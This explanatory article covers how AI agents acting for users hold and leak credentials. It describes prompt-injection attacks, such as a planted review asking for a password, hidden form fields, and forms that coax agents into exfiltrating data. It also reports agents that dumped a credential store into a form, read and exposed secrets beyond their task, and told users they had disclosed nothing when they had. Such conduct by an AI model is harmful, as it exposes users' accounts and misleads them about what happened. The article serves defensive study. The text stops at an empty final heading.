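# Protecting a user's login token from disclosure by an AI agent acting on the user's behalf

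## What is a login token, and how does an agent come to hold one?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it read pages and files, call tools and act in steps towards a user's goal. People use agents to book travel, buy goods, file forms and write code. Much of this work happens inside the user's accounts, and a service gives access to an account only to someone who presents a credential, which is anything that proves who is acting. Credentials include passwords, one-time codes, session cookies, access tokens and API keys (strings that identify a program or its owner to a service). Protecting a credential means keeping it from everyone except the user and the service it is for, while still letting the agent do its work.

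A login token is a string that a service issues after a user signs in or gives consent, and then accepts in place of the password. The main kinds are session cookies and access tokens. Suppose a user asks an agent to return a kettle to an online shop and book a courier collection for a day when the user is home. The agent needs access to the shop account, which holds the order and the returns form, and to the user's calendar. The shop uses a session cookie, and the calendar uses an access token.

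### From password to session cookie

The user signs in to the shop with an e-mail address and a password, and perhaps a six-digit code from a phone. The shop checks these once. It then has to recognise the same person at the next click, and HTTP, the protocol by which browsers fetch pages, keeps almost no memory from one request to the next. So the shop's server generates a random string, records it beside the account and sends it to the browser. Bingler, West and Wilander (2025), in *Cookies*, the current revision of the cookie specification, give this example of the line that carries it:

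`Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly`

From then on the browser adds `Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42` to every request it makes to the shop. The server looks up the string and treats the request as the user's.

The string contains no name or password. *Session Management*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a randomly generated secret of at least 64 bits, which the sixteen characters above just reach. The word `Secure` restricts the cookie to encrypted connections, and `HttpOnly` stops scripts in the page from reading it. So a model that reads the shop's page will not normally find the cookie there, unless the agent's software includes a tool for reading browser storage. The browser still sends the cookie with every click the agent makes.

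*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that browsers keep cookies in local files and in memory, where malware on the same machine can read them. The site decides how long a cookie lasts, and one with an expiry date can survive a browser restart. NIST advises against letting ordinary session secrets persist across restarts, but the paper notes that cookies often have long lifetimes, which is why a customer can return to a shop weeks later and still be signed in.

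### Why a copy is as good as a login

The shop's cookie is a bearer token, which means it works for whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in every way that any other party in possession can, without proving that they also hold a cryptographic key. Google's Chrome developers describe cookies as bearer tokens in the same sense. A thief who pastes the string into another browser therefore sends the shop the same proof as the user does. Some services watch for signs of fraud during a session and may ask for a fresh sign-in when something looks wrong, but they can't distinguish the thief from the user by the string alone.

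This is also how a stolen token gets past two-factor authentication. The service checks the second factor at sign-in, then issues the cookie as a record that the check succeeded, so someone who copies the cookie can use it without passing the check.

Criminals now rent out tools for doing this. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes a phishing kit whose sellers charged from $120 for ten days' use. Its customers sent tens of millions of messages a month, reaching more than 500,000 organisations. A victim who followed the link saw an imitation sign-in page. The kit passed the victim's password to the real service, then displayed the service's request for a second factor on the imitation page. Once the victim completed that step, the service issued a session cookie and the kit kept a copy. Changing the password afterwards did not shut the attacker out unless someone also revoked the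 active sessions.

Two-factor authentication is still worth having because it stops an attacker who has only the password. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that it can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. However, it doesn't stop an attacker who already holds the cookie.

### How OAuth replaced the shared password

The calendar belongs to a different company from the agent. In the past, the agent's makers would have asked for the user's calendar password, because applications used to get a user's data from another service by signing in as the user. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the core standard that the bearer-token document accompanies, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and services had to keep supporting passwords despite their weaknesses.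 The application got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. A user who wanted to cut off one application had to change the password, which cut off all of them. A break-in at any one application exposed the password and all the data it protected.

OAuth gives the application its own string, called an access token. In Hardt's example, a user wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. The user signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, so the printing service never receives the password. Once the user approves the request, the server issues the printing service an access token.

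Connecting a calendar to an agent follows the same pattern, with the agent's software in the printing service's place. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* gives the steps for a program on the user's own computer:

1. The program opens the browser at Google's authorization page, where the user signs in.
2. Google shows a consent window with the program's name and the access it wants. Google's *Class CalendarService.ScopeConstants*, a reference page for programmers, words one read-only permission as "See and download any calendar you can access using your Google Calendar".
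3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the program with an authorization code.
4. The program exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token.

In Google's sample reply, the access token is `1/fFAGRNJru1FTz70BzhT3Zg`. It is a `Bearer` token that lasts 3,920 seconds (a little over an hour). The program sends it in a header with each calendar request, much as the browser sends the cookie. The token's scope, which is what it permits, includes `calendar.readonly`. The token also has an audience, which is the service where it is valid. Google tells developers that an access token issued for its calendar service does not give access to the user's contacts.

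The refresh token is a longer string that the program sends only to the authorization server, to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. It works even while the user is away, until it expires or the user revokes it. Google tells developers to keep it in long-term storage, which may be the user's disk or, for an agent that runs in the cloud, a company's server. Jones and Hardt recommended access tokens that last an hour or less, so that a leaked one soon becomes useless, but this helps little if the refresh token leaks too. Google can now tie a refresh token to a private key on the user's device, though its access tokens remain bearer tokens. The user can revoke a refresh token simply by removing the program in the account settings, without changing the password or affecting other connected programs.

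Someone who stole the calendar's access token could therefore read the user's appointments for about an hour, while stealing the shop's cookie would let them do nearly anything the user can do on the shop's site until the session ends.

### What the agent reads, and why it can repeat it

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a language model, a memory, tools, and the environment on which the tools act. Some tools, such as a search or a file reader, fetch information, and others, such as one that sends e-mail, change things. The model plans the task and picks the tools, although larger systems sometimes use separate models for planning and acting.

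*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a short cycle that an agent repeats when it works on websites. The software gathers the content of the current page and sends it to the model with the user's task. The model replies with an instruction, such as clicking the button labelled "Continue". The software carries out the instruction, the page changes, and the cycle repeats. In the kettle errand, one pass finds the order in the account's history, another opens the returns form, and several more fill it in.

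The model's context is everything it can read at a given moment. Some agents receive the page's underlying code, some screenshots, and some both. In each case, the shop's own text is mixed with customer reviews and advertisements. The context also includes the user's messages, the earlier steps of the task, and tool results such as a confirmation e-mail, a list of free afternoons from the calendar, or the contents of a file. If the agent has lasting memory, the context may also include material from previous tasks.

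Anything in the context can end up in an output, because the model composes each output from the context as a whole. Much of an agent's work involves copying text, such as an order number from an e-mail into a form, and it can copy a password that the user pasted ten messages earlier in the same way. Training and instructions can make this unlikely but not impossible. The password could appear in a chat reply, but also in a form field, a web address, a file or an argument to a tool, where the user may never look. A secret that never enters the context cannot be copied this way. This is the reasoning behind credential brokers, which are programs outside the model that hold the secret and add it to approved requests.

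### Three ways to give an agent authority

The crudest way is for the user to hand over the secret itself, by typing the courier's password into the chat or saving an API key in a configuration file that the agent's software loads. A pasted password enters the context immediately, while a key in the file may stay out of it until the agent opens the file for another reason, such as fixing a bug. Pasting a password also brings back most of what Hardt objected to in 2012, because the password doesn't limit what the agent can do in the account, and the user can revoke the agent's access only by changing the password.

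An agent can also work in a browser where the user has already signed in. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that run as extensions in the user's active browser, with access to its open tabs and live sessions. Such an agent is already signed in when it opens the shop's site, so no one has to show the model a secret. But it can also act as the user at the bank if that session is open, and the user never saw a consent window for that access. Other agents start a browser with no saved cookies on the user's machine and sign in during the task. Still others run on a remote machine. OpenAI's Operator, one of the agents in the study, let users enter their credentials there and could preserve them for later sessions, which leaves the login on a computer the user does not control.

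The third way is a token issued for delegation, like the one for the calendar. It is the only one of the three that lets the user approve a stated scope and later revoke that one grant. But the service has to offer it, and if the shop has no such interface for returns, the user has to use the browser or the password instead. A delegated token can still reach the model if careless software prints it in a tool result rather than keeping it in the code that makes the calendar request.

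One errand can combine all three. Here the agent uses the signed-in browser for the shop, a delegated token for the calendar and a pasted password for the courier.

### Disclosure, misuse and prompt injection

An agent with this authority can cause harm through disclosure or misuse. Disclosure is a secret reaching a third party, meaning anyone other than the user and the service that the credential is for. For example, the agent might type the courier's password into the comments box of the shop's returns form. Misuse is a harmful action taken with a secret that has stayed where it was. The agent might change the delivery address on the shop account and order six more kettles without the cookie ever leaving the browser. Hiding a password from the model prevents the model from disclosing it but doesn't prevent misuse, because an agent that is signed in can still click whatever the user could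 click.

The recipient of a disclosed secret often has no criminal intent. The operator of the shop's site may have no use for a courier password, but its database will store whatever is entered in the comments box. A phisher, by contrast, builds a page to collect secrets. Kim and colleagues note that outside providers write some of the tools that agents call, and the provider's code receives whatever the model passes to such a tool. The chat platform receives everything the user pastes into the conversation. People who can read logs may also receive secrets. Jones and Hardt warned against putting tokens in web addresses because browsers and servers keep addresses in histories and log files that they may not protect well.

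Some disclosures and some misuse begin with prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call it indirect when the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the agent later retrieves, and direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input. Prompt injection is possible because the task and the page reach the model through the same context. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this a blurred boundary between data and instructions. The attacker can use a public comment, a review or an advertisement, without breaking into anything. Shapira and colleagues found that such text works well when it looks like help with the task at hand. On the kettle's product page, an attacker might post a review that poses as a notice from the returns department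 and asks for the customer's password, which would lead to disclosure, or one that tells the agent to confirm a new delivery address, which would lead to misuse.

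## How do credentials leak when nobody is attacking?

Credentials also leak during ordinary work, without phishing or planted instructions. In most of these leaks, a secret enters the agent's context or files for a good reason, and the software then copies it to several other places, some of which other people can read.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe how credentials leak as a chain of five stages. They work for Corvic, which sells a credential vault, so they have a commercial interest in recommending one, but the chain is useful even without the vault.

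1. Introduction: someone puts a reusable secret into a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration.
2. Propagation: the software copies the secret into the model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages.
3. Trigger: something prompts a disclosure or a misuse. This can be a prompt injection, but it can also be an ordinary mistake by the model.
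4. Execution: the service accepts the secret and permits whatever its scope allows, such as reading, deleting or publishing data.
5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the agent after the task has ended.

### One pasted key, many copies

Suppose the user returning the kettle also wants to follow the parcel without opening the courier's site every day. The courier gives customers API keys, so the user pastes one into the chat and asks the agent to write a small tracking program.

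The chat history now contains the key, and the provider stores that history so that the user can come back to it. The agent then tries the key by running a command that includes it, and a log records the command. If the agent has lasting memory, it may save a note about the courier account with the key inside, and may retrieve that note during an unrelated task. The agent may also write the key directly into the tracking program, because that is the shortest way to make the program work, and the user may share the program with a friend. If the courier's server rejects a request, the error message may repeat the whole request, including the key. That message goes back into the context, and the user may paste it into a public forum to ask for help.

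Deleting the original chat message removes only one copy of the key. The user has to revoke the key to make every copy useless. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats by likelihood and impact, using their own judgement rather than measurements. They gave a secret pasted into a prompt 25 out of 25, the same score as indirect prompt injection. They also argue that a credential broker can eliminate introduction and propagation, and they tested this claim on their company's vault.

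### Secrets that the agent reads from files

Secrets also enter the context when a coding agent reads a project's files. Endor Labs, a software security company, points out that these include `.env` files, which store a program's settings and often hold real keys. The model can then copy a live token into new code. The developer may have told git, the program that records a project's versions, to leave the `.env` file out of the published project, but that instruction doesn't cover the file with the new code.

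Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It then collected all of the computer's environment variables (named settings that programs can read) and exposed live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the exposed secrets included production passwords and HR tokens. Udinmwen adds that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, which may be why the behaviour recurred. Part of the evidence is the assistant's own written admission, which is weaker than a log of the commands it ran.

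Developers also put keys into the files that tell a coding agent how to work on a project. *The New .env*, the security vendor Radware's own study, examined public repositories (published project folders) that had leaked a credential through such a file. In two-thirds of them, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, such as its setup guides. These developers had pasted a live key into the agent's instructions to make the agent work.

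### Program output that returns to the model

Some of the clearest evidence comes from agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, usually with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a random sample of 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace.

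The researchers first searched the skills' instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as the prefixes that providers put on their keys. They then kept the 3,156 skills in which a credential seemed to flow somewhere risky, such as a log or a network request, or in which the instructions suggested unsafe handling. They ran each of these with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, each marked so that they could trace it. Every skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with a planted instruction. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and judged whether each use of a credential was declared and necessary.

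One study confirmed problems in 520 skills, or 3.1% of its sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written. The carelessly written skills had 1,371 flaws, 1,007 of which (73.5%) exposed secrets through output, mostly because of debug logging.

Debug logging means printing a value so the developer can check what the program is doing. In an ordinary program, the value appears in the developer's own terminal, but an agent's software captures what a script prints and adds it to the model's context, because that is how the model receives the result. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token. The tokens could then spread in the same way as the pasted courier key, and anyone able to question the agent could ask for them.

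The 73.5% is a share of exposures rather than thefts, because a token in the context has not necessarily reached a third party. Of the 437 careless skills, 200 exposed a credential in at least two of three ordinary runs. The other 237 did so in at most one, and leaked reliably only when the content included a planted instruction. Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 affected skills leaked during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with that breakdown. The 200 is the safer figure for skills that leak through carelessness alone.

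A further 249 flaws, in 107 skills, were secrets written directly into code, documentation or configuration files. One web-scraping skill came with a working set of session cookies, which every installed copy sent with each request. About 72% of the hard-coded cases showed signs of AI-assisted development in their commit messages (the notes that developers attach to saved changes). Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that coding assistants spread the habit, but they don't report how often the same signs appear in skills without hard-coded secrets. After developers removed secrets from their own repositories, the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks (independent copies made by other people).

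### Saved approvals

In the five-stage chain, a trigger comes between copying a secret and disclosing it. When the software copies the secret into a folder that the user later publishes, the secret leaks without a further trigger.

Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file inside the project. The rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command, in which case any password in the command goes into the file as plain text. Claude Code tries to keep this file out of git by adding it to an ignore list on the user's computer. But the list isn't copied with the project, and it has no effect on a file that git already tracks.

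The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file on public GitHub, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one secret. Those 1,122 copies held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. In half of the affected repositories, the secret had been public for at least 217 days. Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked, but one company confirmed that its key had been live.

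Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in older versions of projects, shared team settings files, and saved chat transcripts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). Deleting the file isn't enough because git keeps the old versions. Apiiro advises first replacing every credential the file has ever held, then cleaning up.

The risk grows with use because each approved command adds a line to the file, and few people reread it. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. A security professional at ironPeak described committing a file full of database passwords and API keys. Agents can also commit the file themselves. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit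 that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file.

A scan of software packages found a higher rate. *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (TechTalks, 2026) reports that 428 of about 46,500 packages included the settings file, and 33 of those files (nearly 8%) contained live credentials. The scan that found a rate of 1.1% in repositories used a different definition of a secret, so the gap may not reflect a real difference between repositories and packages.

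A model more careful with secrets would not fully solve this, because ordinary code saves the rule after the user clicks. Apiiro reproduced the problem with recent models, and KIberblick reports that Claude Code was the only one of 16 coding agents examined that saved full commands this way by default. The remedy is to strip secrets from the rule before saving it. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of Claude Code said the company is considering this.

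### Messages between agents

Larger systems divide a task among several agents, and the messages between them can also contain copies of credentials. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private information such messages carry. The researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the system 29 sensitive facts, of which the task needed three. Five models, all from 2024, attempted each scenario both as a single agent and as a pair in which a coordinator delegated work to another agent. The researchers counted a leak whenever a fact the task didn't need appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

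| Where the unneeded fact appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, pair of agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the pair | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the pair | 46.7% |

In 41.7% of the runs with a pair, sensitive data leaked into an internal message or the memory but not into the final answer, so checking only the answer would have missed the leak. On a smaller sample, the models also passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. This is closer to disclosure in the strict sense, because an outside company may run the tool.

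Attacks seem to have made little difference. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs in the half of the scenarios without an attack, about the same as in the rest. El Yagoubi and colleagues also report a rate of only 28% to 35% in attack-free tests of four popular agent frameworks, and they attribute the gap to attacks. Their own breakdown rules that out, so the true rate without an attacker remains uncertain.

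The percentages also don't apply directly to credentials. The scenarios concerned personal and business data, and about four in five of the detected leaks were paraphrases, such as a mention of diabetes treatment in place of a diagnosis code. A paraphrase can still reveal a diagnosis, but a password works only if it is copied exactly. The habit of passing along the whole context when the other agent needs only a small part of it still puts credentials at risk, because a coordinator that forwards the entire conversation also forwards the courier's key.

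El Yagoubi and colleagues also built a filter that masked unneeded facts in internal messages and memory. Across 120 test scenarios, the filter cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

### What a count of exposed keys can prove

Agents can also expose credentials in public posts. Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network where only AI agents can post. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) scanned nine days of its content, about 137,000 posts and 346,000 comments from 27,269 agents. They found 572 matches for API-key patterns, from 101 agents. At least one match had the format of an Anthropic key.

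A pattern match proves only that someone posted a string with the shape of a key. The string may be a sample key from documentation or one that a language model made up. Even a key that a service did issue may no longer have worked, or may not have belonged to the agent's user. The 572 matches may also include the same key more than once, since about half of all comments on Moltbook were exact duplicates. Zhang and colleagues report no check on whether any of the keys were real. The scan shows that up to 101 agents, fewer than one in 250, may have published a key.

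Raw counts of leaked secrets may include many that don't work. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting secrets, looked at public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. These files tell the agent's software how to start each tool, and people often put the tool's key in them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets and confirmed that 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid. Some of the rest may also have worked, because a scanner can't test every kind of credential.

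The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites GitGuardian figures showing that public GitHub commits exposed nearly 29 million secrets in 2025, up 34% in a year, and that AI-assisted commits leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. But Kenney and colleagues quote GitGuardian's earlier count for 2024 as 23.8 million, which would make the rise only about a fifth, so the 34% must rest on a different baseline. They warn that such totals depend on what the detectors cover, what counts as a secret and how the company treats duplicates. The doubled rate for AI-assisted commits doesn't establish that coding assistants cause the leaks, since people who use them may work on different projects, and they still decide what to publish.

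Many keys can end up in such files because most MCP tools need one. Astrix Security, which sells products for managing these credentials, surveyed 5,205 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static keys, while only 8.5% used OAuth. Unlike the calendar's access token, a static key has no built-in expiry, so a forgotten copy can remain usable for years. GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked in 2026.

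## Why would an agent put private data or a credential into a web form?

*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, April 2026) describes a test on a website for a made-up pie business. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for managing logins. The site's enquiry form asked for an email address and other routine customer details. The agent ran on the open-source platform OpenClaw with dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model that lacks the usual safety restrictions. Its standing instructions mentioned its tool for managing credentials, but the researchers told it only to complete the form. The agent put its whole credential store into the email field as one comma-separated line, including passwords, API keys and access tokens for GitHub.

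The case shows that an agent can disclose credentials through an ordinary form without an attacker asking for them. The agent could reach every secret in the store, and no software between the model and the page stopped it from entering a list of passwords in a box meant for one email address. Kirk and Daly don't report the number of attempts, so we can't tell from their test how often this happens. The test is also weak evidence about stronger models. In Okta's other tests, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models were often more cautious, though not consistently.

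Kirk and Daly don't explain why the agent did it, but it may have failed to pick one value out of the store. Two larger studies identify causes that also affect better models. An agent may fill in fields that are in the page's code but invisible to the user, and it may search for something to put in a field when the user hasn't given an answer.

### Fields that the user cannot see

A browser stores each page as a structured set of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM, and uses style rules to decide how each element looks. A style rule can hide a text box by making it transparent or shrinking it to nothing, but the box and its label stay in the DOM. A user might see only a box for an email address, while an agent that reads the DOM may also receive boxes for a home address and an API key. If the user has said "fill in this form", the agent may fill in all three.

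Dos Santos, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Fill This Form*, call this attack Ghost Field Exfiltration. They built 100 web pages that each showed only an email box and a submit button but also contained hidden boxes. The pages imitated five kinds of site, including finance, government and job sites, and the hidden boxes on each page were for one of five kinds of data. The pages contained no planted instructions. The researchers gave invented data to Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, and told it to fill in each page. They tested each page once with each of three Claude models, for a total of 300 runs.

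The table gives the share of runs in which the agent sent everything that the hidden fields asked for.

| Data requested by the hidden fields | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that identify the user | 25% | 45% | 95% |
| Details about the user's work | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| The user's location | 40% | 45% | 80% |
| Infrastructure secrets, such as API keys | 0% | 0% | 40% |
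| Cryptocurrency assets | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| All pages | 19% | 27% | 64% |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of pages. Two-fifths of the pages asked for secrets, which the two stronger models never sent in full. On the remaining pages, Sonnet sent everything 45% of the time and Opus about 32%. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the models recognised sensitive kinds of data but not the trick itself. If so, how well a credential is protected depends on whether it looks like one. API keys and private keys have distinctive formats, but a password can look like any other word, and the paper doesn't report a separate result for passwords.

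The zeros also come from only 20 pages for each kind of data. A model that sent infrastructure secrets on 14% of such pages would have about a 5% chance of sending none across 20 pages.

The stronger models were much more likely to send the user's data when the user had pasted it into the chat. In those runs, Sonnet sent everything 45% of the time and Opus 39%. When the agent had to get the data from an open PDF or a web address, the paper reports rates below 12% for both models. That figure can't be quite right for Sonnet, because its overall rate of 27% implies an average of about 18% for those two routes, but the gap is still wide. The researchers suggest that the model treats pasted data as data the user has already agreed to share. Haiku's rate was high for all three routes.

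Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) lists hidden form fields as a browser-specific attack and reports that new safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0% on a test set of four such attack types. The later results don't necessarily contradict this, because Anthropic doesn't give the size of the set or the contents of its forms, and a safeguard that looks for malicious instructions would find none on the ghost-field pages.

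Dos Santos and colleagues also ran the extension in a mode where it acts without asking the user. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now calls this mode "Skip all approvals" and warns that nothing checks the agent's actions automatically. In the current default mode of the extension's newer side panel, the software screens each action first. The researchers did not test that mode, so the ghost-field rates don't apply to it. The permissions guide also says that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it enters potentially sensitive information, while Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering sensitive data as prohibited. If the model decides what counts as sensitive, it could apply either rule to an API key but not to a home address.

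Dos Santos and colleagues propose a check that compares the fields in the DOM with those on the screen and flags any that appear only in the DOM. They haven't tested it. It would make the agent's view of the form match the user's, but it would not flag visible fields that collect too much information.

### Fields that the user left unanswered

People often skip a box that they can't or don't want to fill in, or abandon the form. An agent tries to finish the task, so it may search for an answer instead. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it does.

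They distinguish the sources that the user has authorised for a task from the sources that the agent can reach. Suppose the user returning the kettle gives the agent a short note with the item, the purchase date and the reason for the return. The note is the authorised source. But the agent is also signed in to the shop, so it can reach the order history, address book, billing details, support messages and membership profile. If the form requires something that is missing from the note but present in the account, there is an information gap. A disclosure can then develop in three stages:

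1. Source escalation: the note has no order number, so the agent opens one account page after another to find it.
2. Context accumulation: everything on those pages enters the agent's context, including relatives' addresses and the user's tax number.
3. Guidance-amplified disclosure: the form has optional boxes with friendly advice beside them, such as a suggestion that a summary of earlier support chats could reduce follow-up. The agent fills these boxes with what it has just read.

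A site's operator can get an agent to enter private data or a credential by controlling only the form's fields, help text and error messages. The agent is still working on the user's task, so a defence that checks for a change of goal may not detect this.

The researchers built local websites for four tasks: a job application, a shop return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They tested three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to a browser) with six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, running each available combination ten times per task. Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37% when the note was incomplete and the form was suggestive.

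That figure is a score, not the share of runs that leaked data. It combines 36.2% for the user's own information with 38.6% for information about other people, such as relatives and travelling companions. The score for the user's own information is the average of two measures: the fraction of sensitive categories that the agent disclosed, and the same fraction weighted by each category's sensitivity. For example, the return task has five categories with a total weight of 16. An agent that disclosed only the support history, which has a weight of 4, would score 22.5%, the average of one-fifth and one-quarter. The figure includes only runs in which the agent completed the task.

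In one comparison, the wording of the form had a strong effect even though the user let the agent use all the ordinary account pages. With neutral wording on the returns form, no model scored above 2.6% for disclosing the user's information. With suggestive wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.9% and GPT 5.4 scored 85.8%. Three other models stayed at zero but were worse at completing the return, with success rates of 10% to 60%, so being able to finish a form doesn't imply good judgement about what to put in it.

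Cheong and colleagues call the information gap the main cause of disclosure and report that closing it cut disclosure by more than half. In their travel-booking tests, however, several models disclosed more when the note was complete, apparently because they no longer had to work on the missing field and followed the form's suggestions instead. The gap and the wording can each cause disclosure alone. When the researchers removed both, agents completed 83.3% of tasks, and none of the failures involved unauthorised disclosure.

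Some agents invented an answer instead of searching for one. In the job application, the note lacked the applicant's email address, and three of the models made one up in every run. This disclosed nothing private, but the site rejected the applications. Email addresses have a predictable format, so an agent can easily guess at one. It is more likely to search for an order number, which is harder to guess.

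### Why telling the agent to hold back was not enough

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Cheong and colleagues tried to apply it through written instructions. In a mild version, they told the agent that the note should normally be enough and encouraged it to avoid sensitive sources. In a strict version, they listed the sources it could use and the fields it could submit, and told it to leave any other field blank.

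Despite the instructions, agents could still open the restricted pages and did, so private data entered their context. The instructions could reduce disclosure only when the agents decided what to submit, and their effect depended on the form. In the medical task, the sensitive boxes were mostly separate from the required ones, and the strict version of the instructions eliminated disclosure. In the travel task, two models became so cautious that they typed placeholders such as "N/A" into required boxes, and the site rejected the forms.

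Across all tasks and frameworks, the strict version reduced disclosure and raised the share of runs that succeeded without unauthorised disclosure from 10.3% to 23.3%. Its main drawback was that agents completed fewer tasks. Only 29.8% of runs succeeded at all, down from a baseline reported as 41.1% in one part of the paper and 52.8% in another. These figures imply that about one in five completed tasks still disclosed something. The paper's introduction lists this figure as 77%, but that number matches the share of all runs that either failed or disclosed something. The instruction worked better for returns, where the share of runs that succeeded without disclosure rose from 21.7% to 56.7%.

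Evidence from real shopping sites also favours removing data over telling the agent to ignore it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,080 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay with no attacker. Each request came with background, such as a chat history or an email, that mixed useful details with irrelevant ones such as a divorce or a monthly income. Agents typed some of the irrelevant details into search boxes, and revealed them about five times as often through what they clicked and browsed. Instructions to protect privacy did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. Removing the irrelevant details before the task started raised task success by up to 17.9%. The three OpenAI models tested are now old, so these rates may be out of date.

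For the kettle, the user can put the order number in the note and keep the courier's password out of the chat. This helps only with the fields the user foresees, since the site's form can always include others.

### A check before submission

Cheong and colleagues therefore tested a check that runs after the agent has filled in the form but before the data reaches the site. They call it submission-time verification, and it works as follows:

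1. The agent finishes the form, and the software holds the submission back.
2. A second model, separate from the agent, receives the user's note, a list of the required fields and the completed form.
3. The second model looks at each optional field and marks it as authorised if its contents appear in the note or follow from it. Otherwise it marks the field as unauthorised.
4. It passes every required field, whatever the field contains, because clearing one would make the task fail.
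5. The software clears the unauthorised optional fields and sends the rest.

In a test with one framework and three models on all four tasks, again with an incomplete note and a suggestive form, the check reduced the score for disclosing the user's information from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for other people's information from 43.9% to 1.4%. Task success stayed at 65% because the check never changes a required field.

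The check depends on what the user has authorised and which fields the site requires. The user's note served as the record of authorisation. A user who just says "return my kettle" supplies no such record, so the agent's software would have to create one or ask the user for one. The researchers prepared the list of required fields in advance, although a working product could read it from the page's code.

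The exemption for required fields weakens the check. GPT 5.4 put an employer's name and a job title, neither of which was in the note, into a required box about professional experience, and the check passed them. The site's operator also decides which boxes are required, so a hostile site could require a password, and under the rules above the check would pass whatever the agent typed there.

A check at the submit button can also come too late. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 15,000 sites from the million most popular. On 38.5% of them, scripts from other companies had installed code that could capture keystrokes. At least 3.2% of the sites sent captured input to another company's server. Some of these companies used email addresses for marketing even when the visitor never submitted the form. Clearing a secret from the box after the agent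 has typed it may therefore not help, so it is safer to check each value before the agent enters it.

Asking the user to approve the finished form has a similar weakness. By then the agent has already read the sensitive pages and filled in the boxes, and the user is likely to confirm a form that looks complete. The user also cannot rely on what the agent reports. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 browsing sessions in which an agent had leaked a private fact, often just by opening a revealing page. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details or account information.

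*GapLeak* tested only personal data, not passwords, session cookies, access tokens or API keys, so the 96% reduction isn't direct evidence about login tokens. The check could even approve the disclosure of a credential. If the user's note includes the courier's password, the check treats the password as authorised and has no rule against sending it to the shop. Protecting a credential instead requires checking whether this particular site is the service the credential is for.

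### What eight browser agents did with a password

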